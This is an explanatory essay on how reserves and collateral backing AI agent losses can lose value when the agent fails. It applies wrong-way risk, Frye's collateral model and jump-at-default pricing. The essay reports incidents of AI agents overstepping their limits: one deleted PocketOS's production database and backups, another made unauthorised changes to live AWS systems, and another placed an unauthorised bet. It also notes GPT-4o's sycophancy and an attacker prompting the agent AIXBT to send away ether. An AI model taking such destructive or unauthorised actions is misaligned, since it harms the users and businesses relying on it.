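# Backing AI agent losses with collateral that can fall when the agent fails

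## What a reserve for AI agent losses is, and what wrong-way risk means

An AI agent is a program, built on a large language model, that takes instructions in ordinary language, plans its own steps and acts on other systems, such as by moving money, changing databases or placing orders. A reserve is a set of assets that whoever must compensate the victims of an agent's errors sets aside in advance to pay their claims. The reserve can pay only what its assets are worth on the day of a claim, and some assets tend to be worth least on that day. People in finance call this wrong-way risk.

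An accident in February 2026 had most of the elements of wrong-way risk. Lobstar Wilde, a trading agent that the OpenAI employee Nik Pash had built to manage a holding of memecoins (crypto tokens with no business behind them), misread a stranger's plea for a donation and sent away everything it held. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* puts the intended gift at 52,439 tokens and the actual one at about 52.4 million, worth roughly $250,000 at the market price. Blockchain transfers are irreversible. The recipient reportedly raised only about $40,000 from the tokens because there were few buyers. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, values the same holding at $441,000. The two valuations probably differ because they were made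 on different dates. The token's price rose after the accident, and Crypto News Australia's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User* reports that the holding was later worth more than $420,000.

The tokens were the agent's own, so no customer had a claim. Suppose instead that they had belonged to a customer, who lost $250,000, and that the operator had pledged $300,000 of a token it had issued to cover such losses. News of the mistake spreads, holders of the operator's token sell, and its price halves. The pledge is now worth $150,000 against a debt of $250,000. A pledged asset's fall at failure is the fraction of its value that it loses because of, or together with, the failure that triggers the claim. In this example it is one half. The halving is hypothetical (the real token went up), but holders have an obvious reason to sell a firm's token when the firm's product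 has just failed in public.

### Who may owe the compensation

Most agents involve more companies than Lobstar Wilde did. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds, and the resulting 30-hour outage also harmed PocketOS's customers, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, Anthropic supplied the model (Claude Opus 4.6), Cursor built the agent around it, PocketOS deployed the agent, and Railway, the cloud host, let a single command wipe the backups too. A rental firm that could not find its bookings that weekend might have wanted to sue any of the four.

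The business that deploys the agent is the easiest to hold liable. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), cited in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same work cites *Mobley v Workday* (2024), in which a federal court in California let a claim proceed that the vendor of an AI screening tool had acted as the employer's agent, so companies further up the chain may also be liable. The model provider's liability is the least clear. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, places the essential gaps in liability law mainly with model developers. The Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to keep developers careful, but Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents that settle who pays. According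 to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), no legal regime yet divides responsibility among the companies in such a chain, and no court has ruled on an agent's act as such.

Contracts partly determine who bears the loss, mostly in the provider's favour. OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with exceptions (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026, *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*). Under such a cap, a company that pays $2,000 a month could recover at most $24,000, whatever the agent destroyed. When a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's production database, the chief executive promised a refund as a goodwill gesture. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines a user whose agent loses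 $10,000 on an unauthorised bet and concludes that at present nobody has to pay it back. That may be about right for a private person who runs an agent on their own account, but it is too strong for an airline with a chatbot.

An underwriter, which takes on a risk of loss in return for a premium, may also owe money when an agent fails, possibly without having planned to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agent developers, deployers and model providers need cover for damage to their own systems and for claims by others. It reports that as of March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was "silent", meaning that it came from existing cyber, professional and general liability policies that insurers had never priced for it. Insurers have begun to write exclusions in response. Until those exclusions spread, some insurers owe money on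 agent failures for which they have collected no premium and, presumably, set nothing aside.

### What can stand behind the promise

A promise to compensate is worth as much as the assets behind it. The simplest backing is the balance sheet of the firm that made the promise, but claimants must then share with its other creditors whatever the firm still owns after the loss becomes known. Other industries have found this insufficient for large risks. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng et al., 2026) lists what construction, online retail, medicine and finance use instead, and the main types also apply to AI agents.

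| Backing | Whose assets | In place before the loss? | Familiar use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet | The firm that owes | Nothing set apart | Ordinary business contracts |
| Escrow | The buyer's payment, in a third party's hands | Yes, up to the payment | Online marketplaces |
| Posted collateral | The party making the promise | Yes | Crypto lending, derivatives |
| Insurer's capital | The underwriter | Yes, but shared with its other policyholders | Malpractice cover, performance bonds |
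| Pooled fund | All the members | Some paid in, some only promised | Clearing houses |

Escrow is the cheapest of these to set up, but it protects only the fee. A third party holds the agent's fee and releases it once someone has verified the work. In an example from Hua, Peng and colleagues, a customer asks an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars for a fee of $2. If the agent loses the $10, the escrow returns the $2, but that was the customer's own money, so the $10 loss remains uncompensated. A bigger fee would not help, because it would also be the customer's own money. Escrow cannot hold the $10 in the same way, because the agent needs it before anyone can check the work. Fee escrow is enough for a slide deck or a report, where the most likely harm is paying for bad work. When the work gives the agent control of money or systems, something else has to cover the principal. The Agentic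 Risk Standard, the payment scheme that *Quantifying Trust* proposes, adds an underwriter and collateral for that purpose.

Collateral is an asset that one party pledges and that the other may take if the first breaks its promise. A careful taker values it below its market price, and this discount is called the haircut. With a 20% haircut, $100 of shares secures $80 of debt. Some assets need a much larger haircut. A holding of Lobstar Wilde's tokens priced at $250,000 fetched about $40,000 in a quick sale, so it would have needed a haircut of about 84% to be valued at what it sold for.

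The amount of collateral may also change over the life of a contract. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, defines a margin agreement in *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019) as one that requires a party to hand over more collateral once the other's exposure to it passes an agreed level. Some contracts also allow this demand, known as a collateral call, when the debtor's credit worsens. The arrangement saves the debtor money in good times because it can use assets in the business that would otherwise sit idle as collateral. But the call comes when the debtor is least able to meet it. For example, the Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026) traces the default of Archegos Capital Management, a heavily indebted investment firm, to a massive collateral call that it did not meet after sudden moves in a few technology stocks that rose and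 fell together.

A prefunded reserve holds money that its owner paid in before the loss, so no one has to collect it afterwards. A pooled fund may be only partly prefunded. For example, the members of a clearing house, which stands between the buyers and sellers in a market, share losses through a default fund. The Committee's definition of a default fund includes both contributions that members have paid in and contributions they have only promised. Two funds of the same stated size can therefore hold very different amounts of money when a loss occurs.

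### Wrong-way risk

*Counterparty Risk FAQ* (Brigo, 2011) describes wrong-way risk as the extra risk a party bears when the value of its contract and the other side's default are correlated "in the worst possible way for you". What the debtor owes rises just as the debtor, or its collateral, weakens. Wrong-way risk is specific when the cause lies in the debtor itself and general when it lies in the wider market.

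A company creates specific wrong-way risk when it sells put options on its own stock. A put gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, say $50. If the stock drops to $20, the company owes the buyer $30 per share, and whatever caused the drop has probably also made the company less able to pay. A firm that posts its own bonds as collateral creates the same kind of risk. As the Risk.net glossary entry *Wrong-way risk (WWR)* notes, the debt may stay constant while the collateral loses value.

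Brigo illustrates general wrong-way risk with an oil swap between a bank and an airline. The bank agrees to pay the airline a fixed price for oil and receive the market price. If the fixed price is $80 a barrel and the market price rises to $120, the airline owes the bank $40 a barrel. But the airline's fuel bill has also gone up, so it is more likely to default just when a default would cost the bank most. The oil price affects both the amount owed and the chance of default, so this can happen without anyone at the airline making a mistake.

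The bank has right-way risk if the same swap is reversed, so that the airline pays the fixed price and receives the market price. Airlines normally protect themselves against expensive fuel this way. The airline then owes money only when oil is cheap, and it owes more as falling fuel costs make it better able to pay. A recession that lowered the oil price and also emptied aircraft would undo this benefit, because the airline would owe money while its revenue was falling.

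In its 2026 guidelines, the Basel Committee warns that collateral may protect much less than expected if its value tends to fall as the debtor nears default, or if the value of the contracts tends to rise. With agents, the claim usually appears all at once, when the agent makes its mistake, so most of the risk that builds gradually comes from the collateral. An operator that pledges its own token creates specific wrong-way risk. If it pledges ether, a widely traded cryptocurrency, and earns its income from crypto traders, the risk is closer to general wrong-way risk, because a slump in the whole market would shrink both the collateral and the business. The Committee also advises banks to look beyond formal ownership and consider treating a link as specific wherever the debtor depends heavily on the asset economically. By that test, shares in a separate company whose only large customer is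 the operator would be poor collateral for the operator's obligations.

### Three ways a reserve fails

Sometimes the owner set aside too little. In the insurance scheme that Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University, a provider might deposit one ether and promise a tenth of an ether for each proven violation. The contract funds claims in the order users file them, so ten successful claims empty the deposit and the eleventh user waits until the provider tops it up. That may be tolerable if failures happen one at a time. In a common failure, one fault, such as a defect in a shared model, causes losses for many customers at once, so their claims would arrive together. Trout and colleagues estimate that over 80% of deployments use models from three providers. A larger deposit would cover more claims, but leaving the extra money idle is costly.

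A reserve of the right size can also lose its value, as in the example of the operator's token. Adding more of the same asset doesn't reliably solve this problem. If the operator had pledged $600,000 of its token, a fall of half would have left $300,000, enough for the $250,000 claim. But a fall of 90% would have left $60,000, and if the token had become worthless, no amount would have been enough. At some point the owner has to make the reserve hold different assets.

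A reserve can also fail because nobody can get at its assets in time, even if the assets are sound. The Basel Committee tells banks to check that they can enforce their rights to collateral and to allow for delays in reaching it. A rental firm that has lost a month of bookings may close long before a court releases a government bond from the reserve. The firm needs quick access, through a custodian with clear instructions or a rule that settles claims without a lawsuit. A larger reserve would not save it if the money took just as long to reach.

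Lost value and late access are sometimes hard to separate. Lobstar Wilde's old holding had a market price of $250,000, brought in $40,000 when its new owner sold in a hurry, and would have had a price above $420,000 some time later. It would have been a bad asset for someone with a bill to pay that day, but might have been a good one for someone who could wait. Wrong-way risk causes harm mainly through lost value, but it can also block access if the failure that creates the claim bankrupts the operator and a court freezes its assets.

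AI agents have so far provided little evidence of how a reserve can stay solvent when the failure that creates a claim also lowers the value of what backs the reserve. Trout and colleagues doubt that past claims will be much of a guide even once insurers have collected them. They say the length of task an agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, so a loss table would soon be out of date. There is also hardly any record of an agent reserve under stress. Insurers, derivatives dealers and stablecoin issuers have faced the same problem with real money, and for now their experience has to stand in for most of the missing record.

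## How an agent failure can lower the value of its own reserve

An agent's failure can weaken the reserve behind it in four ways. The company at fault may lose credit, share value or token value. A fault in a shared model may lead many customers to claim against the same money. Investors may mark down the shares of AI companies as a group, including shares that insurers and guarantors own. The agent may also damage the market or protocol where the reserve is held. There is good evidence that companies lose value after failing in public, but the evidence for the other three is weaker, partly because few agent failures have been large.

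### The party at fault loses value

When a product fails badly, investors expect lawsuits, refunds and lost customers, so they sell the company's shares and the price falls. Lenders worry about the same things and charge the company higher interest. If the company pledged its own shares as collateral, that collateral loses value before any customer has proved a claim. Even a company that pledged nothing becomes less able to pay claims, because it has more trouble raising money.

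The best-measured case is the outage of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. It did not involve an AI agent. CrowdStrike's shares had closed at $343.05 the day before. McKenna (2024), in *CrowdStrike shares down nearly 10% after global Microsoft outage*, reported them down around 9% by mid-afternoon, and Struta and Sabater (2024) put the fall over the first two trading days at more than 25%. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike claws back market value after triggering largest IT outage in history* gives a low of $217.89, 36% below the last price before the outage. The shares took almost four months to recover, reaching $343.50 on 12 November, according to Google's price page *Crowdstrike Holdings Inc*. A customer who had taken $10 million of these shares as collateral on 18 July would have held about $6.4 million at the low.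 The collateral would have regained its full value by mid-November, too late for a customer who needed the money in August.

The outage explains only part of CrowdStrike's fall from $398.33 on 9 July to $200.81 on 5 August, although CMC Markets' *CRWD Stock* attributes the fall to it. The first $55 of the decline came before the outage, and shares fell sharply worldwide on 5 August. By late August CrowdStrike was still down about 20%, while its rivals SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks had gained 25.4% and 8.3%, according to Claims Journal's *CrowdStrike Earnings to Shed Light on Fallout From Global Windows Outage* (2024). Investors treated the failure as CrowdStrike's own, so this was specific wrong-way risk, and collateral made of its rivals' shares would have gained value.

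Most corporate crises cost shareholders less. XM's *CrowdStrike in cursed grip of corporate klutz club* cites a study of 70 companies whose share prices fell by about 12% on average, with large differences by industry and type of crisis. A failure outside a large company's main business may barely affect its share price. In March 2026, flawed guidance from an internal AI agent at Meta exposed restricted company and user data for two hours. Meta rated the incident high severity, but its shares only edged lower, according to Parameter's *Meta Platforms (META) stock edges lower amid internal AI data leak incident*.

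Tokens can fall sharply after much smaller losses. AIXBT is an AI agent that posts commentary on crypto markets and has its own token. According to its maintainer, an attacker got into its dashboard on 18 March 2025 and prompted it to send away 55 ether, worth about $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reports that the token was down more than 21% on the day, to around $0.094. CrowdStrike's shares fell by a similar percentage in two days after the company crashed millions of machines. However, one day's price doesn't show how long the token's fall lasted or how much of it was ordinary volatility in a small token.

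Lobstar Wilde's token instead rose about 32% after the mistaken transfer, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026), presumably because the story attracted buyers. A memecoin's price depends on attention, so I would not expect a company that sells a service to benefit in the same way.

### Many customers claim at once

A failure shared by many customers can exhaust a reserve even if its assets keep their price. Suppose an insurer holds $5 million against 1,000 customers, each of whom can claim up to $100,000. If 1% of them have a loss in a normal year, the claims come to at most $1 million. Now suppose 300 of the customers use the same model, and a defect in it leads 100 of them to claim the full $100,000. The claims come to $10 million, and the insurer can pay only half. The 900 customers without losses now hold policies from an insolvent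 insurer.

How likely this is depends on how many agents share a weak point. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have over 80% of deployments, according to a report by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures that Trout and colleagues cite. Trout and colleagues add that nobody systematically tracks what share of deployed agents relies on these three providers. The 80% is therefore a rough guide to market share and doesn't measure how many agents would fail together. If the three had equal shares, a flaw at one provider would affect about 27% of deployments, or fewer if it were limited to one of that provider's models.

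Trout and colleagues argue that one provider's failure might do limited damage because each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider. A backup helps most in an outage, when the developer can see that the model has stopped. It helps less when the model keeps running but does the wrong thing, because the agent may have deleted the data or sent the money before anyone switches. A provider can also introduce a fault through a deliberate change. In 2025 OpenAI made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later after many users found the model sycophantic.

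Spreading customers across model providers would not remove the other shared causes of loss that Trout and colleagues list. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing, storage and networking that agents run on. Researchers found a vulnerability that affected every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product and could have exposed customer data. A malicious instruction might spread from agent to agent, although such attacks have so far appeared only in research demonstrations. Agents from different companies might trigger one another, as trading algorithms have done in flash crashes. A single appeal court ruling could widen liability for every insured company at once, whichever model it used.

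*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no publicly marketed product that covers the accumulated losses from one model provider's failure. Insurers can reinsure hurricanes because a hurricane comes from outside and has a measurable strength. A model that starts to hallucinate after an update has neither feature, which is one reason no market in AI catastrophe bonds had formed by June 2026. Leung and colleagues also argue that a premium large enough to cover the worst case would be more than customers would pay. They would count a serious provider failure that caused widespread losses without much disruption to insurance as evidence against their view.

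For now, insurers protect themselves with exclusions and with policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Salangsang (2026) recounts in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* that an executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error. If those claims averaged $1 million, they would total $10 billion. Some insurers exclude such events altogether, which keeps their reserves solvent but leaves the loss with the companies that deployed the agents, many of which have nothing set aside.

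CrowdStrike's outage hit many customers at once, and the company's own value fell too. The analytics firm Parametrix estimated direct losses of at least $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, according to Cyware's *CrowdStrike Disruption Direct Losses to Reach $5.4B for Fortune 500, Study Finds* (2024). CrowdStrike had $4.04 billion in cash and short-term investments in the month of the outage. That would not have covered even those losses, and the company would have had to sell new shares at a depressed price to raise the rest. It has not had to do so. Delta Air Lines, which put its own losses at $500 million, sued in October 2024, and CrowdStrike disputed the claim, according to PYMNTS's *CrowdStrike Claws Back $30 Billion Lost to Mass Tech Outage*.

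### Investors mark down AI companies together

After an AI agent fails seriously at one company, investors may also doubt other companies that use similar technology and sell shares in them. An insurer that owns those shares then has less money to pay claims. A guarantor whose own business depends on AI also has less, even if that business had nothing to do with the failure.

AI shares move together. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts companies by how strongly their returns follow a common AI factor and compares the most and least exposed around major model releases. The exposed companies' extra return was stronger around releases, though an important part of it built up gradually at other times. Those were mostly reactions to good news. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines news that hurt some companies. Around an event on 24 February 2026 that investors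 read as confirming what agents could do, the sharpest falls were among service vendors whose revenue was most directly threatened by agents. After a labour-market report on 5 March, the vendors' shares barely moved and financial companies did worse. The study suggests that which companies fall together depends on the news, but it is exploratory, and in February trading rose almost as much in its comparison group as among the vendors.

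A single piece of news can also lower share prices across much of the industry in one day. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 17% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival the leading American ones at a much lower cost. The PHLX index of chip shares fell about 9% and the Nasdaq Composite about 3%. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips; they were not reacting to an agent failure. But a reserve spread across ten suppliers of AI chips and equipment would have been much less diversified than it looked.

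Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a sell-off, and that even insurers with no AI customers would lose money on their investments. The size of the loss would depend on what they own. An insurer with a tenth of its assets in shares would lose 1.2% of its assets if those shares fell 12%. A guarantor whose main asset was a stake in an AI company could lose far more.

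The link between one agent's failure and a general sell-off is still conjecture, and the rise in the share prices of CrowdStrike's rivals is evidence against it. If a failure looks like one company's mistake, customers may move to a competitor. Investors would have more reason to sell the whole group if the fault seemed common to the technology, such as an attack that worked on every leading model.

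### The agent damages the market that holds the reserve

If an operator keeps its reserve in a token that its agent also trades, the agent can lower the reserve's value by mistakenly selling a large amount of the token and pushing down its price. If the reserve is held in a crypto lending protocol, the agent can trigger a fault that drains the protocol. In both cases, the reserve loses value even if nobody's opinion of the operator has changed.

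Lobstar Wilde's accident shows the price effect on a small scale. It gave away about 5% of the token's total supply, and ForkLog reports that the recipient's sale drove the price down. Whale Alert reports that the $40,000 came from selling only part of the tokens, so the loss from selling quickly may have been smaller than the 84% implied by comparing that sum with the value of the whole holding. A reserve in the same token would have been worth least during the sale, which matters if a contract automatically values or sells collateral at the current price.

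Software has also caused trouble in larger markets. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) reports 20 algorithmic trading errors since 2010, found by searching regulators' websites, and attributes them to AI-driven systems. None of them appeared in four prominent databases of AI incidents. Many of these systems were presumably older trading programs and not agents built on language models, but insurers who rely on those databases will probably still underestimate how often automated trading goes wrong.

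An agent can also damage the systems through which claimants reach a reserve. Amazon's coding agent Kiro made unauthorised changes to live systems at Amazon Web Services, according to OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026). At least two outages followed, one lasting 13 hours, and disrupted tools that customers use to manage costs. Amazon blamed user error. If a custodian's payment system had depended on the affected service, claimants would have had to wait for payment, although the reserve would have kept its value. There is no well-documented case of an agent ruining the market in which the reserve for its own errors was invested.

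### How large a failure has to be

Most agent losses so far have been too small to move any public price. The deletion of PocketOS's database became famous because PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, described it in a post that drew more than 6.8 million views, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway recovered the data within days and changed its system so that such a command no longer deletes everything immediately. None of the four companies involved had publicly traded shares at the time. The main harm was the outage, and a modest reserve in almost any widely traded asset would have covered it. PocketOS's bigger problem might have been getting an insurer to pay, since Salangsang notes that cyber policies usually assume an intruder,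 and this incident had none.

A failure that affects many customers at once can still be small. In 2010 a faulty update from the security company McAfee affected about 1,600 business customers and 11,000 consumers, and McAfee reported about $15 million in lost revenue, according to Struta and Sabater. How large a failure must be to cause trouble depends mostly on what backs the promise. The thresholds below are rough judgements from a handful of cases.

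| Backing | Loss at which it may weaken | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own small token | About $100,000 | AIXBT's token fell 21% in a day |
| A start-up's unsecured promise | One or two large claims | Little cash, and new investors may stay away |
| A specialist insurer's capital | Tens of millions of dollars, if many customers claim together | One defect can trigger many policies |
| Shares in a large technology company | Billions of dollars, from a fault in its main product | CrowdStrike lost over a third; Meta barely moved |
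| A broad portfolio of shares | Tens of billions of dollars or more | No agent failure has yet done this |
| Cash or short-term government debt | Probably none of these amounts | Its value doesn't depend on AI companies |

The dollar size of a claim does not reliably predict how far the price of own-issued collateral will fall. CrowdStrike lost about $30 billion in market value, more than five times Parametrix's estimate of the direct losses to CrowdStrike's largest customers, because investors were also pricing in lost future business. A small operator with one product stands to lose a larger share of its value, and its token may become almost worthless, as the token behind the stablecoin TerraUSD did in 2022.

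*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes about $20 billion as the apparent limit of what commercial insurers could cover and asks whether the leading AI developers could pay damages of that size. A failure that large would probably come with claims from many customers and a fall in AI share prices. A developer that had planned to pay by selling shares or borrowing would have to do so while investors were reassessing the whole industry.

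## Calculating a reserve when losses and collateral move together

If a failure can take a third off a company's share price, as CrowdStrike's did, a reserve made of such shares has to start out larger than the loss it covers. Let V be the reserve's value before the failure, L the loss it must pay, and d the fall at failure. Afterwards the reserve is worth V(1 − d), so it can pay in full only if

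V(1 − d) ≥ L, which means V ≥ L / (1 − d).

For a loss of $100 million, the condition gives these amounts:

| Fall at failure (d) | Reserve needed before the failure | Extra needed because of the fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m | $0 |
| 30% | $143m | $43m |
| 60% | $250m | $150m |
| 90% | $1,000m | $900m |

The required reserve grows slowly at first as d rises, then very quickly. If the collateral falls one percentage point more than expected, the owner needs about $2 million more when d is 30%, but about $111 million more when d is 90%. Small errors in d therefore matter most for the assets whose prices are hardest to predict.

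The fall has to count everything that lowers the proceeds between the failure and the payment, including any drop the owner causes by selling. A haircut protects the claimant only if it is at least as large as this fall, d. For example, an underwriter that applies a 30% haircut to an operator's token counts $143 million of tokens as $100 million of cover. If the token then falls 60%, the tokens are worth $57 million. The same rule would apply to collateral in a scheme such as the Agentic Risk Standard.

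Adding cash greatly reduces the reserve needed. A reserve that is half cash and half a token that falls 90% loses 45% of its value, so $182 million is enough to cover the $100 million loss. A reserve held only in the token would have to be $1,000 million. If the token may become worthless, a half-and-half reserve has to be $200 million, but then the $100 million of cash covers the whole loss and the tokens add nothing.

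### A rare failure hidden in an average

Suppose an underwriter covers a group of agents that can fail in two ways. An ordinary failure has a 10% chance each year, costs $10 million and leaves the reserve's value unchanged. A common failure has a 1% chance each year, costs $100 million and cuts the reserve's value by 60%. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume at most one failure occurs each year.

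Over a century the underwriter would expect ten ordinary failures and one common failure. The average fall in the collateral across those eleven failures is 60% / 11, or about 5.5%. Putting 5.5% into the formula gives a reserve of $105.8 million, which would pay for an ordinary failure ten times over. But in the common failure the reserve would be worth $42.3 million, leaving claimants $57.7 million short. Paying them in full would have required a reserve of $250 million.

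Weighting failures by their cost helps, but not enough. The two kinds of failure each contribute $1 million to the expected annual loss, so the cost-weighted average fall is 30%. The formula then gives a reserve of $143 million, which would shrink to $57 million in the common failure. Using either average, 5.5% or 30%, is a mistake because the reserve either keeps its value or loses 60% in any given failure.

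The underwriter probably wouldn't detect the problem from its own records. There is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a common failure. In that time the underwriter would expect to pay for one ordinary failure, with no fall in the reserve, and might reasonably conclude that d is zero.

The required reserve also depends heavily on how much insolvency risk the underwriter accepts. If it accepts a 1% chance each year of being unable to pay, $10 million is enough, because that covers every ordinary failure. If it accepts only a 0.5% chance, it needs $250 million.

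Underwriters can make a related mistake by studying losses and prices separately. Suppose one team finds a 1% annual chance of a $100 million loss, and another finds a 1% annual chance that the reserve's assets fall 60%. If the two events were independent, the chance of both in one year would be 1% × 1% = 0.01%, or once in 10,000 years. But if the same failure always causes both, the chance is 1%. When both happen, a $100 million reserve is $60 million short, so the average shortfall is $600,000 a year. An underwriter that assumed independence would charge for an average shortfall of only $6,000 a year.

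### One factor behind defaults and collateral

Banks have a similar problem with secured loans, because a recession makes more borrowers default and also lowers the value of what they pledged. Frye (2000), in *Collateral Damage*, modelled this with one shared factor. Frye, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, used three equations, which look like this with slightly simpler symbols:

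A = pX + √(1 − p²) Y

C = qX + √(1 − q²) Z

Collateral = μ(1 + σC)

X is the state of the economy, which is negative in bad years. A is the borrower's financial condition, and the borrower defaults if A drops below a threshold. p, which is between 0 and 1, is the borrower's sensitivity to the economy, and Y is the borrower's own luck. C, q and Z are the corresponding quantities for the collateral. X, Y and Z are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The square roots keep the spread of A and C the same for any p and q. μ is the average value of the collateral per dollar lent, and σ is the collateral's volatility.

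The bank recovers the value of the collateral, up to the amount of the loan. For a given state of the economy, default and collateral depend only on separate luck, so the expected loss is a simple product:

expected loss = chance of default × expected share of the loan lost.

A bank that wants to survive all but the worst 0.1% of years sets X to −3.09 and calculates both terms. Frye's main example is a loan with a 5% chance of default and an average loss of 10% if the borrower defaults, where p = q = 0.5 and σ = 20%. The default threshold for a 5% chance is −1.645. The slump alone moves A by 0.5 × −3.09 = −1.545, so slightly bad luck is enough to cause default, and the chance of default rises to 45.4%. The slump also lowers the collateral's average value by 0.5 × 20% × 3.09, or about 31%. Working back from Frye's figures, collateral worth about $1.08 per dollar lent would drop to about 75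 cents. The expected loss if the borrower defaults rises from 10% to 26.1%.

The bank therefore needs capital of 45.4% × 26.1% = 11.8% of the loan. CreditMetrics and CreditRisk+, two models banks used at the time, let the default rate rise in a slump but kept the average loss at 10%. That method gives 4.5%, well under half of Frye's figure.

Good collateral made the error worse. Frye compared this loan with a poorly secured loan to a safer borrower that had the same expected loss in an average year, 0.5%.

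| Loan | Chance of default | Average share lost | Capital if collateral ignores the economy | Capital in Frye's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well secured, weaker borrower | 5% | 10% | 4.5% | 11.8% |
| Poorly secured, safer borrower | 1% | 50% | 9.2% | 11.0% |

The older method made the well-secured loan look about twice as safe as the other, even though it actually needed slightly more capital. For banks that couldn't run the full model, Frye suggested assuming that a default on a secured loan would lose the full amount, and lowering the chance of default so that the expected loss stayed the same. A loan with a 5% chance of losing 10% would become one with a 0.5% chance of losing 100%. An underwriter could treat an operator's pledged tokens the same way, and would then not need to estimate how far they fall in a crisis.

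Frye knew of no study that had estimated q, so assumed it equaled p. The true value may be higher, because struggling borrowers neglect their equipment and buildings, and struggling banks rush to sell whatever they seize. But q is low for cash and Treasury securities. US corporate bonds tend to recover less in years with many defaults, but estimates of how much less vary widely.

For a group of agent operators, X could stand for the reliability of a model they all use. A higher p would then mean that the operators' failures depend more on the shared model. With Frye's other numbers, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the share of operators that default from 45% to 92% in the worst 0.1% of years. The value of q would be close to zero if the operators had pledged Treasury bills, and probably high if they had pledged shares in the model's developer.

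However, Frye leaves out any direct link between a borrower's own luck and the value of its collateral, on the grounds that the effect on a bank's capital is minor. This is reasonable for a bank with thousands of borrowers, since one borrower's bad luck hardly affects it. But an operator that pledges its own token has this kind of link, and a reserve that covers only that operator can't spread the risk across many borrowers. Frye's model is therefore more useful for general wrong-way risk than for specific wrong-way risk.

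### When the price jumps at the moment of failure

People often describe the link between two risks with a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely they move together. Correlation understates the link when a rare event always causes a large fall. In the example with two kinds of failure, suppose the reserve's assets also have ordinary price swings with a standard deviation of 30% a year. The correlation between the common failure and the assets' return is then only about −0.2, even though the common failure takes 60% off the price every time. For a volatile token with a standard deviation of 80% a year, it is about −0.07. The correlations are this weak because nearly all the price movement happens in years without a common failure.

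A correlation of −0.2 looks weak and is easy to misuse. Suppose someone uses it as the strength of the link between the operator's condition and its collateral in a model like Frye's. With 30% volatility, the model predicts that the collateral would fall by about 16% on average in the worst 1% of years. A reserve based on that figure would be $119 million, but the real fall of 60% would reduce it to $48 million.

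A better approach is to put the fall into the model directly. *Jumping with default*, by Mercurio and Li, makes market prices jump when a counterparty (the other party to a contract) defaults. *Analytical valuation of vulnerable derivative claims with bilateral cash flows under credit*, by Miguélez and Buescu (2024), extends the method to contracts in which either side may default. In their model, a share price moves randomly from day to day and also changes by a fixed percentage at the first default. They calculated that when the price is certain to fall 15% at default, the fall appears as a correlation of only about −13% to −21%, depending on how likely default is.

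The main example is a five-year contract between a dealer and a client on $500 million of shares, at a price fixed in advance. Each side has a 3% chance of defaulting per year, and a party owed money recovers 60% of it after a default. If the share price doesn't react to a default, the two sides' default risks roughly cancel, and the dealer asks for no upfront payment. If the price falls 30% at default, the dealer should ask for about $7.0 million upfront.

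Multiplying three figures gives a rough estimate of this number: a default probability of about 15% (3% a year for five years), a 40% loss on the money owed, and a 30% fall in the price. The result is 1.8% of the contract, or $9 million. The full model also includes smaller effects, which bring the figure down to $7.0 million.

The $7.0 million is the average cost of the risk, and it would be far too small as a reserve. If the share price had otherwise stayed the same, a 30% fall at default would create a debt of $150 million, of which the creditor would lose $60 million. A dealer with many unrelated contracts can collect $7.0 million on each and pay for the few that produce losses. An underwriter whose customers all use the same model can't rely on this, because many of its contracts may produce losses at the same time.

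These jump sizes are realistic. Miguélez and Buescu compare them with the collapse of Archegos, whose five main stocks fell between 30% and 50% in three days, and whose dealers lost more than $10 billion in total. But the right jump size for a particular contract is hard to estimate, because it can be inferred from few traded instruments and historical data are scarce. With 60% recovery, assuming a 30% fall instead of a 20% fall changes the price of the $500 million contract by about $2.4 million. Miguélez and Buescu recommend calculating the price under several what-if scenarios.

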